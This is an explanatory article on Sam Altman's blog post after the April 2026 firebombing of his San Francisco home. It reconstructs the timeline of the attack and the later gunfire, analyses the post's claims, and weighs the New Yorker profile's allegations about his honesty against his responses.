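# Sam Altman's blog post after the April 2026 attack on his home

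## The profile, the attack and the post: the events of April 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Early on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail, a bottle of fuel with a lit fuse, at his home in the city. Later that day Altman published a post on his personal blog about the attack, a magazine article on him, his own mistakes and the future of artificial intelligence. People began arguing over the post at once, and much of the argument depends on the timing of events. Some news reports from those days got the order wrong, or counted an incident as an attack on Altman when it may not have been one.

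Altman was born in Chicago in 1985. He dropped out of Stanford University after two years and co-founded Loopt, a location-based social networking app for phones, which Green Dot later bought for $43.4 million. In 2011 he joined Y Combinator, a firm that backs young technology companies, and he has led OpenAI since 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023 (the 2023 firing) but took him back within days.

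OpenAI's stated mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either. Some people who build advanced AI, and many who oppose it, also talk about extinction risk, the possibility that it kills all or nearly all people.

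### The days before the attack

On Monday 6 April, The New Yorker published its profile of Altman, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The full title continues "Can He Be Trusted?" The profile ran to 16,000 words, and Altman took part in it, as Fortune noted. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and examined how Altman had gathered power at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). The attack came four days after the profile was published and the gunfire six days after, although the same news story describes them as "bookending" its publication.

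That same week, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, announced a model called Mythos that could find unknown security flaws in open-source software, including programs that had been in use for decades. Open-source code runs inside many other products, so a flaw in one program can expose organisations that have never heard of it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ability "unsettling" and reported the official reaction. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly questioned technology chief executives about the security of AI models before the release. Trump administration officials urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos on their own systems, and British financial regulators were reportedly hurrying to assess the risks.

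Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone in Indianapolis shot at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had that month backed a plan for a data centre in his district. (Data centres are large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI.) Platformer reported that 13 shots were fired. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The Indianapolis police gave no details of a suspect or motive and said the FBI was helping with the investigation, according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The note makes it very likely that the shooting was connected to the data centre, but it gives no reason to link the shooting to anything in San Francisco.

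Gibson's was the most violent of a small group of cases. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a nonpartisan Princeton University project that tracks political violence, told the Post that in the past year it had recorded at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data-centre construction.

### The attack on 10 April

The most detailed account of the attack is an FBI agent's sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which supports the federal charges of 13 April against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in the state case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) includes the usual reminder that a complaint "merely alleges that crimes have been committed".

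Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 am Moreno-Gama threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses, both owned by Altman, and ran off. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that it "bounced off the house". Citing the San Francisco Chronicle, Dockery and Camino Gonzalez report in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (2026) that security guards had already put the fire out when firefighters arrived. The state charges, listed in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), fit these accounts of the damage, as they include arson of a gate and, separately, attempted arson.

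Sources differ slightly on the time of the attack. The District Attorney gives 3:30 am, the affidavit 3:37 and Altman 3:45. The affidavit's time is probably the most exact, since the FBI had the surveillance video, but the difference doesn't affect the later disputes.

Villalobos writes that Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00 am and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, though the affidavit paraphrases his words. San Francisco police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document hostile to AI and to the people who run AI companies. OpenAI confirmed both incidents in a statement to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, which also reported that the jail booked Moreno-Gama at around 1 pm.

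Nobody was injured at either place. In early May, when Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty, officials had still not said whether Altman was at home during the attack, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the residence, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) explains. The two counts of attempted murder do not establish that Altman was there, because the charge depends on what the accused intended and did, and does not require the intended victim to have been present.

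One of the federal charges is possession of an unregistered firearm. Villalobos relies on the federal definition of a firearm, which for this purpose includes incendiary devices, so the charge does not mean that anyone fired a gun that morning. The District Attorney separately alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a gun, ammunition and a knife.

### The post

Altman said he had written the post early that morning and had not been sure he would publish it. He published it later on Friday, in the afternoon according to Platformer and in the evening according to The Next Web. Wong (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*, says only that it came hours after the attack. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, mistakenly dated the attack to Saturday 11 April.

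This timing limits what anyone can learn from the post. On the Friday, Dockery and Camino Gonzalez could report an arrest, but the police had not named the man and prosecutors had filed no charges. The affidavit describing the document police found on him became public three days later. Altman may have learned more privately from the police or his own guards, but many of his readers that weekend formed a view of the post before they had any reliable information about the accused man.

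### The gunfire on 12 April

Just before 3 am on Sunday 12 April, police responded to a report of possible gunfire in Altman's neighbourhood. The San Francisco Police Department's account, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), refers to "possible shots fired" and to a car with two occupants that drove past "a residence" at around that time, but does not mention Altman. Officers traced the car to a 25-year-old woman, detained her and a 23-year-old man, searched a home and seized three firearms. They booked both for negligent discharge of a gun.

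Fox News (2026), citing the local news outlet the San Francisco Standard, reports that the car stopped near Altman's property at 1:40 am, someone fired a shot from the passenger window, and Altman's security staff heard it. Surveillance cameras recorded the number plate. SFist (2026), another local site, reports that the car drove past and a passenger fired a single round. Police say they responded at 2:56 am, more than an hour after the time in the Standard's report, and no published account explains the gap.

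Many outlets called this a second attack on Altman. The Standard said his home "appears to have been the target". Gizmodo ran a headline about an alleged second attack, as did the Washington Examiner with *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) began *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, in Fortune, by saying that the home "was attacked twice in three days", but wrote a few lines later that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knew what lay behind the second incident or whether Altman was its target, but later called it "the second attack".

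OpenAI rejected the description. On Monday morning a spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. The company might have had reasons to play the matter down, such as discouraging imitators, so its statement is not conclusive. But it was in a good position to know, since the security staff and the cameras at the property were Altman's.

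The booking supports the same conclusion. The police booked both people on suspicion of firing a gun in a grossly negligent way, not of shooting at an inhabited house, which is a separate and more serious offence in California. Prosecutors can change this, but the booking reflects what the police thought they could support after a search and two arrests.

A car with two people in it passed or stopped near Altman's home in the early hours of 12 April, and there is fairly good evidence that someone in it fired one shot. No public evidence shows that they aimed at the house, knew who lived there, or had any connection with Moreno-Gama. There are no known later reports of a prosecution, plea or dismissal for either of them. The gunfire came more than a day after Altman published his post, so the post cannot have been a response to it.

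### What the public thought of AI that spring

On Monday 13 April, the day prosecutors announced the charges against Moreno-Gama, Stanford University released its annual AI Index, which compiles data on AI and attitudes to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 52% of people across the countries surveyed said AI products and services made them nervous in 2025, up two percentage points from 2024. The figure was 64% in the United States, where nearly two-thirds of people also expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

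The 52% figure is from 2025, so neither the profile nor the attack can have affected it. It is also a fairly mild measure, since a person can be nervous about a product and still use it every day, and the question has little bearing on what people think of Altman or extinction risk. Platformer cites a separate survey more relevant to the disputes over the post, in which a majority of American voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would do people more harm than good. In the same survey, AI was gaining importance for voters faster than any other issue.

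Some voters had already acted on this feeling. In the week of the profile and the attack, a town of about 12,000 people near St Louis voted out every incumbent on its council after they approved a data centre, according to a Politico report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

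## What the post says, part by part

Altman's post opens with a photograph of his family and a few lines about the attack. Three parts follow, covering his beliefs about AI, his view of his own record, and "some thoughts about the industry", a phrase that AIChief's *Night's Fury* repeats from The Verge's report. The post combines a security appeal, a statement of beliefs and an apology. He published it on his personal blog and mostly writes "I", but in places he uses a "we" that can only mean OpenAI.

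The circumstances in which Altman wrote the post affect how much readers can infer from any single word. He describes himself there as "awake in the middle of the night and pissed". In the X message linking to the post, he said he had not been sure he would publish it. *OpenAI CEO's home hit with Molotov cocktail* (Torre News, 2026) reproduces that message. The Free Press Journal ran the message and the post together as one text, so Altman appears to begin the post by doubting whether he would publish it.

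Altman seems to have written at least the opening within a few hours of the attack, and he then had most of a day to revise it. Nobody outside his circle knows whether he did, but the prose suggests that he changed little. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post at length, including the phrase "3:45 am in the morning" and his wish that he had "learned more faster". A sentence of the post quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* is missing a word. A communications department would normally catch such errors. In a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, mirrored by frontpage, one reader suggested that ChatGPT had written the post and another thought it too stilted for that.

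TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* calls the post "intense and emotional". That fits the opening and some of the personal part, but the statement of beliefs reads much more like something a chief executive might say on a conference stage.

### The photograph and the "incendiary article"

The photograph shows Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, and their toddler. "I love them more than anything," Altman wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* (2026). He said the family normally tries to stay private, but he shared the picture in the hope that it would "dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house", whatever that person thought of him. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) also reports this reason.

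Altman was addressing a possible attacker directly, asking that person only to notice who else lived in the house and not trying to win them over. He also calls the man who had just attacked his home "the first person", so he was already thinking about imitators. The appeal carried a risk, since it showed a small child's picture to the people he was worried about. He wrote, "Images have power, I hope," and did not claim to be certain that the appeal would work.

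One Hacker News reader thought the family photograph was also a fair reply to the illustration in The New Yorker's profile, an animated image of Altman choosing among different faces. This is a guess, since Altman doesn't mention the illustration in the passages that news outlets quoted, but it is consistent with his remark about the power of images.

Altman then wrote that "words have power too" and mentioned "an incendiary article about me" that had come out a few days earlier. Someone had told him the day before that the article was coming out at a time of great anxiety about AI and was making things more dangerous for him. He "brushed it aside", but now, in the middle of the night, he thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

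In this passage, Altman reports a warning about the article from an unnamed person, admits that he ignored it, and says he has changed his mind. He does not write that the article led to the attack, but most readers will make the connection because the passage comes straight after a description of a firebomb hitting his house. The Decoder wrote that he believed the attack was tied to the profile, while The Free Press Journal wrote that he suspected a link to "AI anxiety". Both are simplifications, because in the warning as he relates it, the danger came from the combination of a harsh article and people who were already frightened.

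The word "incendiary" makes readers more likely to choose the stronger interpretation. It can describe inflammatory writing or a device for starting fires, and Altman used it a few lines after describing such a device. He later called it a "bad word choice" on X, but no outlet reported that he then changed the post. The Free Press Journal quotes the time as "3:45 am", without the redundant "in the morning" found in other press quotations, but the newspaper more likely tidied the quotation than Altman revised the post.

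Altman had little evidence linking the profile to the attack, only the order of events and an acquaintance's warning. The police hadn't commented on a motive, and the quoted passages contain no evidence that the attacker knew of the profile. After an attack, such a warning would have seemed prophetic to almost anyone, whatever the attacker's reasons.

### What Altman says he believes

Altman then decided it was "as good of a time as any" to address a few other matters, starting with his beliefs. He regards working for everyone's prosperity, empowering people and advancing science and technology as a moral obligation. He expects AI to expand what people can do more than any earlier tool has, and demand for it to be "essentially uncapped". He wrote that "the world deserves huge amounts of AI" and that "we" have to work out how to provide it.

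Saying that the world "deserves" AI goes further than predicting that people will want a great deal of it, which is a business judgement that could be checked against sales. If the world is owed AI, supplying it becomes a duty, and anyone who slows the supply is withholding something from people. Altman may well believe this, but it is also very convenient for a company that sells AI, and someone who wants development to slow down would reject it from the start. The published extracts contain no argument for it.

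The next lines are darker. "It will not all go well," he wrote, in a sentence a reader quoted in the Hacker News discussion. He called the fear and anxiety about AI "justified", on the grounds that society is going through its largest change "in a long time, and perhaps ever". He doesn't single out a particular danger, so somebody worried about losing a job and somebody worried about AI-guided weapons could each take the sentence as agreement. Platformer noticed the effort to find common ground and connected it with a theme of the profile, Altman's skill at reassuring people that he is on their side.

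Altman's position on safety is more specific. Researchers often use the word to mean alignment, the work of getting an AI model to do what people intend. Altman wrote that "we have to get safety right", but the remedy he described is broader than alignment: "a society-wide response to be resilient to new threats". Resilience means withstanding harm, so the phrase implies that the companies will not prevent all of it. That week's news about Mythos shows why someone might think this way. Even if one company's model behaves well, a hospital running old software is still exposed to an attacker who has a different model. The quoted passages don't mention Mythos, though, and Altman's own example was economic. He wanted new policy to help people through a "difficult economic transition" on the way to "a much better future".

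Altman had not thought of this during the night. On the day the profile came out, OpenAI had released a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), the company said it wanted to "kick-start" a conversation with "people-first policy ideas". Its own undertakings were modest. A Hacker News reader quoted them from the paper:

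- OpenAI would collect feedback by email.
- It would start a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants, worth up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models.
- It would host discussions at a workshop opening in Washington in May.

In the post Altman called the need for a response urgent, but the extracts name no bill, tax or deadline.

This part ends with two more beliefs. The first is that "AI has to be democratized; power cannot be too concentrated", which The Decoder summarises as a view that no small group of companies should control the technology. "Democratized" can mean that everybody gets to use AI, or that the public gets to decide what happens with it. A company could give everybody access by selling cheap subscriptions without giving the public any say. Altman discusses both meanings later in the post.

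The other belief is that society will have to adapt as it goes. "No one understands the impacts of superintelligence yet," he wrote, adding that they would be immense (quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). If that is right, any plan made now will need changing, which is a good reason to stay flexible. It is also a reason to treat the "much better future" as a hope, because no one can know that a technology's effects will be good on balance without understanding them.

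The Decoder points out that Altman had said many of these things before. The personal reflections that follow contain more that was new.

### Pride, regret and an apology

Altman begins by saying he is proud of how he "held the line" against the "unilateral control" that, by his account, Elon Musk had wanted over OpenAI. He believes this allowed the company to survive. He had been remembering it as a trial approached in a lawsuit brought by Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and one of OpenAI's founders, who was asking for Altman's removal as chief executive. Altman is also proud that OpenAI built powerful AI against the odds, raised the money for the infrastructure and delivered services on a large scale. He argues that OpenAI has changed the world, as plenty of companies say they will.

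Altman then lists what he is not proud of. He says he was "conflict-averse", which "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He also says he handled himself badly in a conflict with "our previous board", which led to "a huge mess for the company". He says he made many other mistakes, which he does not name, and describes himself as "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation".

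TheWrap introduces Altman's remark about avoiding conflict as if it came out of the Musk trial. In Altman's post, the two are closer to a contrast, because he gives the dispute with Musk as an example of a conflict he did face. His self-criticism is also fairly gentle. Most people would rather have a boss who dislikes confrontation than one who enjoys it, and a person can avoid conflict out of kindness. Avoiding conflict can do real damage, for instance if a leader tells each side what it wants to hear, but Altman does not say in the quoted lines how he avoided conflict in practice.

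The sentence about the board is a more serious admission. It must refer to the 2023 firing, and in it Altman criticises his own conduct and accepts that it had consequences for the company. He was vaguer in *Reflections*, an earlier blog post about OpenAI's first nine years that Fast Company Middle East covered in *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*. There he described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included, which spread the blame over everybody involved. In the 2026 post he again wrote of "well-meaning people", but also said that he had behaved badly. He didn't say what he had done, so a reader who didn't already know the history would learn only that there had been a conflict and that he regretted his part in it.

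Altman then said that everyone had known at the start how high the stakes were, and that personal disagreements would therefore be "amplified greatly". Living through the conflicts, and "often" having to arbitrate them, had been different from expecting them, and "the costs have been serious". An arbitrator settles a dispute between other people. Altman was a party to the conflict with the board, so the word describes only some of the quarrels he had in mind, and it makes him look better than his sentence about the board did.

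Altman's apology is short and unconditional. He writes, "I am sorry to people I've hurt", without naming them or adding the "if anyone was hurt" that often weakens public apologies.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI was now a major platform rather than a startup, so it needed to "operate in a more predictable way", which implies that it had not been predictable enough. This is one of the few places in the personal part where he describes a change he wants to make, and it concerns the company's conduct more than his own. He didn't say how predictability would be measured, and it is unclear from the extracts whether he meant products, management, or promises to the public.

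### The ring of power

Altman begins the part about the industry by asking why there has been so much "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. His answer is "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it." He seems to mean that people who become convinced AGI is possible can't go back to treating it as one technology among others. He then writes that there is a "real 'ring of power' dynamic", which "makes people do crazy things".

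In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring lets its owner dominate others and corrupts nearly everyone who holds or wants it, including people who mean to use it for good. Altman uses the ring to stand for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not for AGI itself. By "totalizing" he presumably means a conviction that comes to override every other consideration in a person's thinking.

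In Altman's post, the corrupting ring is an ambition, not AGI itself, so people can give it up and still build the technology. If AGI were the ring, the lesson would be that nobody should build it, because Tolkien's characters cannot use the ring safely and have to destroy it. "The only solution I can come up with", Altman wrote, was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". PC Gamer joked that he was proposing to share the ring like a hula hoop, but in the post people share AI and nobody has the ring.

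Altman offers "two obvious ways" of getting there: "individual empowerment and making sure democratic system [sic] stays in control". These match the two meanings of "democratized" in his beliefs, that ordinary people have powerful AI to use for their own purposes and that elected governments can overrule the companies that make it. The two can conflict, because a government might restrict the tools that individuals want, and Altman doesn't settle which should take priority in the quoted lines.

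He wrote more about the second. He said it was important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". Laws and norms would change, he wrote, and "we" had to work within that process even though it would be "messy and slower than we'd like". He said OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". A company could have far more influence over AI than any other company, or than most governments, without having "all the power".

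It's also unclear whom Altman means by the people doing crazy things. He was explaining drama "between the companies in our field", so the natural reading includes OpenAI and perhaps Altman himself, though in the extracts he neither says so nor exempts himself. Musk is another candidate, since Altman had just described him as wanting unilateral control.

### The closing request, and what Altman left out

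At the end of the post, Altman sympathized with people who dislike technology and welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate". He wrote that during that debate "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", and he hoped for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

Throwing a firebomb is a tactic, and the meaning of literal explosions is clear enough, but Altman does not define the rhetoric he wanted people to tone down or say what a figurative explosion in a home would be. By putting rhetoric and tactics in one sentence, he asks people who write or speak harshly and people who commit arson to do the same thing, although only the second group has committed a crime. He also limits his welcome to "good-faith" criticism, so somebody has to judge which critics are sincere. "We" could mean the public, the press or the AI companies. The Decoder took the sentence as a request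 to the industry.

Altman did not name the profile, its authors or The New Yorker, so reporters had to identify the article themselves. Torre News wrote that he was "likely" referring to it, and AIChief wrote that this was "widely understood". Given the dates, there is no serious doubt about it. Leaving out the name avoided sending extra readers to the article, but people who came to the post first couldn't easily check whether "incendiary" was fair.

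In the published extracts, Altman does not deny, correct or confirm any specific claim in the profile. His admissions about the board and about avoiding conflict touch on the profile's subject matter, but he made them in his own terms.

None of the passages that news outlets quoted contains the word "extinction". Platformer still found some existential language in the post, and Altman does write about immense impacts, new threats and perhaps the largest change society has ever seen. These phrases convey how big the change might be without saying that it could kill everyone. He was blunter in 2023, when he signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lozano and Oyekanmi report from the court papers that the document police found on the accused man discussed "our impending extinction". Altman can't have been avoiding the word in response to that document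 unless the police had already told him about it.

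## What the New Yorker profile reported and what the post answers

Farrow and Marantz printed Altman's replies to many of the allegations in their profile, which he later called "incendiary". Some of what he told them comes close to the admissions he made in his post, four days after the profile was published.

### How Farrow and Marantz worked

Farrow, who broke the Harvey Weinstein story, and Marantz, a New Yorker staff writer, spent about 18 months on the profile. Farrow told The Verge, in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the published figure of more than 100 interviews was deliberately low and that the real number was "well over a hundred". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with both reporters, the magazine's editor, David Remnick, said they had spoken with Altman six times. Farrow replied that it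 was more than a dozen, including the final fact check.

According to Farrow, people were wary of going on the record at first and much less so by the end. Even so, several of the harshest quotations come from unnamed sources, so readers can't judge what those sources had to gain. The documents are firmer evidence, particularly the memos and notes that two senior OpenAI figures wrote about Altman.

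Farrow told The Verge that he left some material out because Altman convinced him it would be sensational, even if it was true. The reporters spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's personal life that his rivals were spreading. The profile reported that they found no evidence for the claims, which suggests they weren't only trying to damage Altman. It also reported that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom he paid, were pushing the claims.

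### The memos, the notes and the 2023 firing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. According to The New Yorker, the company's chief executive therefore had to be "a person of uncommon integrity", and the six-member board could fire one who proved unreliable. On this view, conduct that another company might tolerate could be grounds for dismissal.

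Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on that board, compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drawing on the company's Slack messages. One memo's list of patterns in Altman's behaviour begins with "Lying". In another passage, Sutskever worried about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". He sent the memos as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*.

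Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, also kept notes. They describe a dispute involving a clause in OpenAI's charter under which it might stop competing with another AI project and start helping it. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As a deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the provision existed even after Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to make a colleague confirm it. Altman told The New Yorker he didn't remember this.

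Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman called in Amodei and his sister Daniela and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said anything. A person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman said he remembered the exchange differently and had accused them only of "political behavior".

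Most of the other material is less serious. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* quotes the profile as saying that neither set of documents "contains a smoking gun". Altman allegedly offered two people the same job, gave conflicting accounts of who should appear on a live stream and misled colleagues about safety requirements. The profile also reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT to users in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and that Altman never mentioned this to the board in many hours of briefings. Board member Tasha McCauley heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a meeting.

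The board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". On a tense call afterwards, the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call say he repeated "This is just so fucked up" and told them, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this, though thezvi points out that he doesn't deny it. The profile's best-known quotation, that Altman is "unconstrained by truth", came from an unnamed board member.

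Farrow also criticizes the people who fired Altman. They took what some of them now call bad legal advice, stopped answering calls and never laid out their evidence, so investors who fought for Altman's return knew very little of the case against him. Some of those investors now say they should have been more concerned. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board after he returned.

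Sutskever and Amodei both later founded companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about anything they say now but a weaker objection to what they wrote before founding them. Sutskever compiled his memos while he was still on OpenAI's board, and the quarrels with Altman in Amodei's notes took place before Anthropic existed. Willison (2023) relayed press reports in November 2023 that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers and tried to have Altman removed.

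### A review with no written report

The departing board members had made an outside investigation a condition of leaving, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm interviewed dozens of witnesses, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found that the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

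Those two findings are compatible, since a board can be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to. Neither shows whether Altman lied. A written report might have shown this, but Farrow and Marantz established that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. The public statement was about 800 words long and described a breakdown in trust. Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages.

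Thezvi calls the review "mostly fake", reading the profile as evidence that the investigators looked for possible crimes and ignored the wider question of honesty. That description seems too strong for an inquiry that went through 30,000 documents, but only a small group can check what it found about the board's central complaint.

Altman told The New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow thinks the statement was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. This dispute is unusual among the profile's allegations because it concerns something Altman told the magazine directly, and because whether each director received the briefing is a question of fact.

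### Y Combinator and Paul Graham

Altman led Y Combinator before he worked full-time at OpenAI. According to the profile, by 2018 several partners had complained about him to Paul Graham, a founder of the firm. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, also a founder, then had a frank talk with Altman. Altman told some partners he would give up the presidency and become chairman. In May 2019 the firm announced that he was "transitioning to Chairman". A few months later it changed the announcement to say he had given up any formal position, and it later deleted that line too. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he learned only much later.

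Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him and told The New Yorker he did not resist leaving. The profile reports that Graham had been clear in private that Altman left because the partners mistrusted him, and once told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

After the profile came out, Graham denied on X that Altman had been removed from Y Combinator because partners distrusted him. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces his replies. Graham pointed to his 2024 statement, which says that when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with Altman in charge, Livingston told Altman he had to choose between OpenAI and Y Combinator. According to the statement, Graham and Livingston would have been content for him to stay at Y Combinator and find someone else to run OpenAI.

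Graham responded to the quotation about lying by recalling a conversation with a partner after Altman had resigned. The partner said that he and others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had assured the founders nobody was unhappy, so he was either "out of touch" or lying. Graham added that every president of the firm tends to say this and that Altman's successor had been mistaken about it too.

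If Graham remembers correctly, the printed quotation turned a remark about two possibilities, on one subject, into a flat accusation. That is a serious challenge to the quotation, but his other replies to the profile are weaker because he confirms that partners were unhappy and doesn't explain the confusion over the chairmanship. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, also noticed that Graham never plainly said he considers Altman honest.

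In a LessWrong discussion titled *Questions raised about OpenAI leaders trustworthiness*, one reader concluded from the dispute that Graham deserved less trust. Another commenter had become slightly warier of Farrow's reporting but still thought that deceptive behaviour had played a real part in Altman's departure. The published evidence makes it likely that mistrust contributed to his departure but does not prove that it was the main cause.

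### Microsoft's complaints and the promised computing power

A senior executive at Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest backers, told the New Yorker that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". The recent grievance was about two announcements OpenAI made on the same day. In one, it reaffirmed Microsoft as the exclusive cloud provider for its "stateless" models, which keep no memory between uses. In the other, it announced a $50 billion deal giving Amazon exclusive rights to resell its business platform for AI agents. Microsoft executives argue that the agents can't work without the models Microsoft has exclusive rights to. OpenAI says the Amazon deal breaks no contract, and a Microsoft representative said the company was "confident" that OpenAI respects its legal obligations.

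The same executive saw "a small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the level of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried. Farrow told The Verge that he doesn't take this as an accusation of the same crimes, and that other people at Microsoft agreed with the remark when he asked them. The remark is still a guess about Altman's future reputation, and it comes from an executive whose company is in a commercial dispute with OpenAI.

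The profile has firmer numbers on a promise about safety research. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by 2023 and the company was growing fast. But its computing power would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold for 1% to 2% of it to equal the amount pledged, and OpenAI dissolved the team the following year. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". The researchers also believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

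### What Altman conceded, recast and left alone

The table sets the main allegations beside Altman's or OpenAI's answer in the profile and the quoted passages of the post.

| Allegation | Answer in the profile | In the post |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled the board before the 2023 firing | He doesn't recall saying he couldn't change his personality | He handled himself "badly" in the conflict, which caused "a huge mess" |
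| He told different people what each wanted to hear | He tends to please people and avoid conflict, which caused problems | He is "not proud of being conflict-averse" |
| He denied that Microsoft's power to block mergers existed | He doesn't remember | Nothing |
| Y Combinator's partners pushed him out over mistrust | Nobody fired him, and he did not resist leaving | Nothing |
| New directors never got the WilmerHale briefing | He believed they all had | Nothing |
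| The Amazon deal conflicts with Microsoft's rights | OpenAI says it does not | Nothing |
| The superalignment team got a fraction of what OpenAI promised | OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work | Nothing on the pledge |

Only the first row contains a real concession, and it is partial. The board complained that Altman had not been candid with it. In the post he regrets how he behaved in the conflict, which is not an admission that he misled anyone.

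The second row gives Altman's own description of the behaviour. He had told Farrow about a people-pleasing tendency and an aversion to conflict, but in the quoted passages of the post he mentions only the aversion. This small difference helps him, because a people-pleaser may say false things to win approval, whereas someone who avoids conflict may just keep quiet.

Altman's silence on the rest isn't an admission. He had already answered most of these points in the profile, he was writing in the hours after the attack, and the trial of Musk's lawsuit was approaching. Altman's lawyers are unlikely to have wanted him to address each allegation on a blog. The "many other mistakes" he mentions could refer to any of the allegations or to none of them.

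### Testing the "conflict-averse" explanation

Farrow told Remnick that Altman's account of conflict aversion was "very likely real", but that it doesn't explain the conduct away. He didn't refer to Altman's post in either interview, so he was judging the explanation Altman had offered during the reporting.

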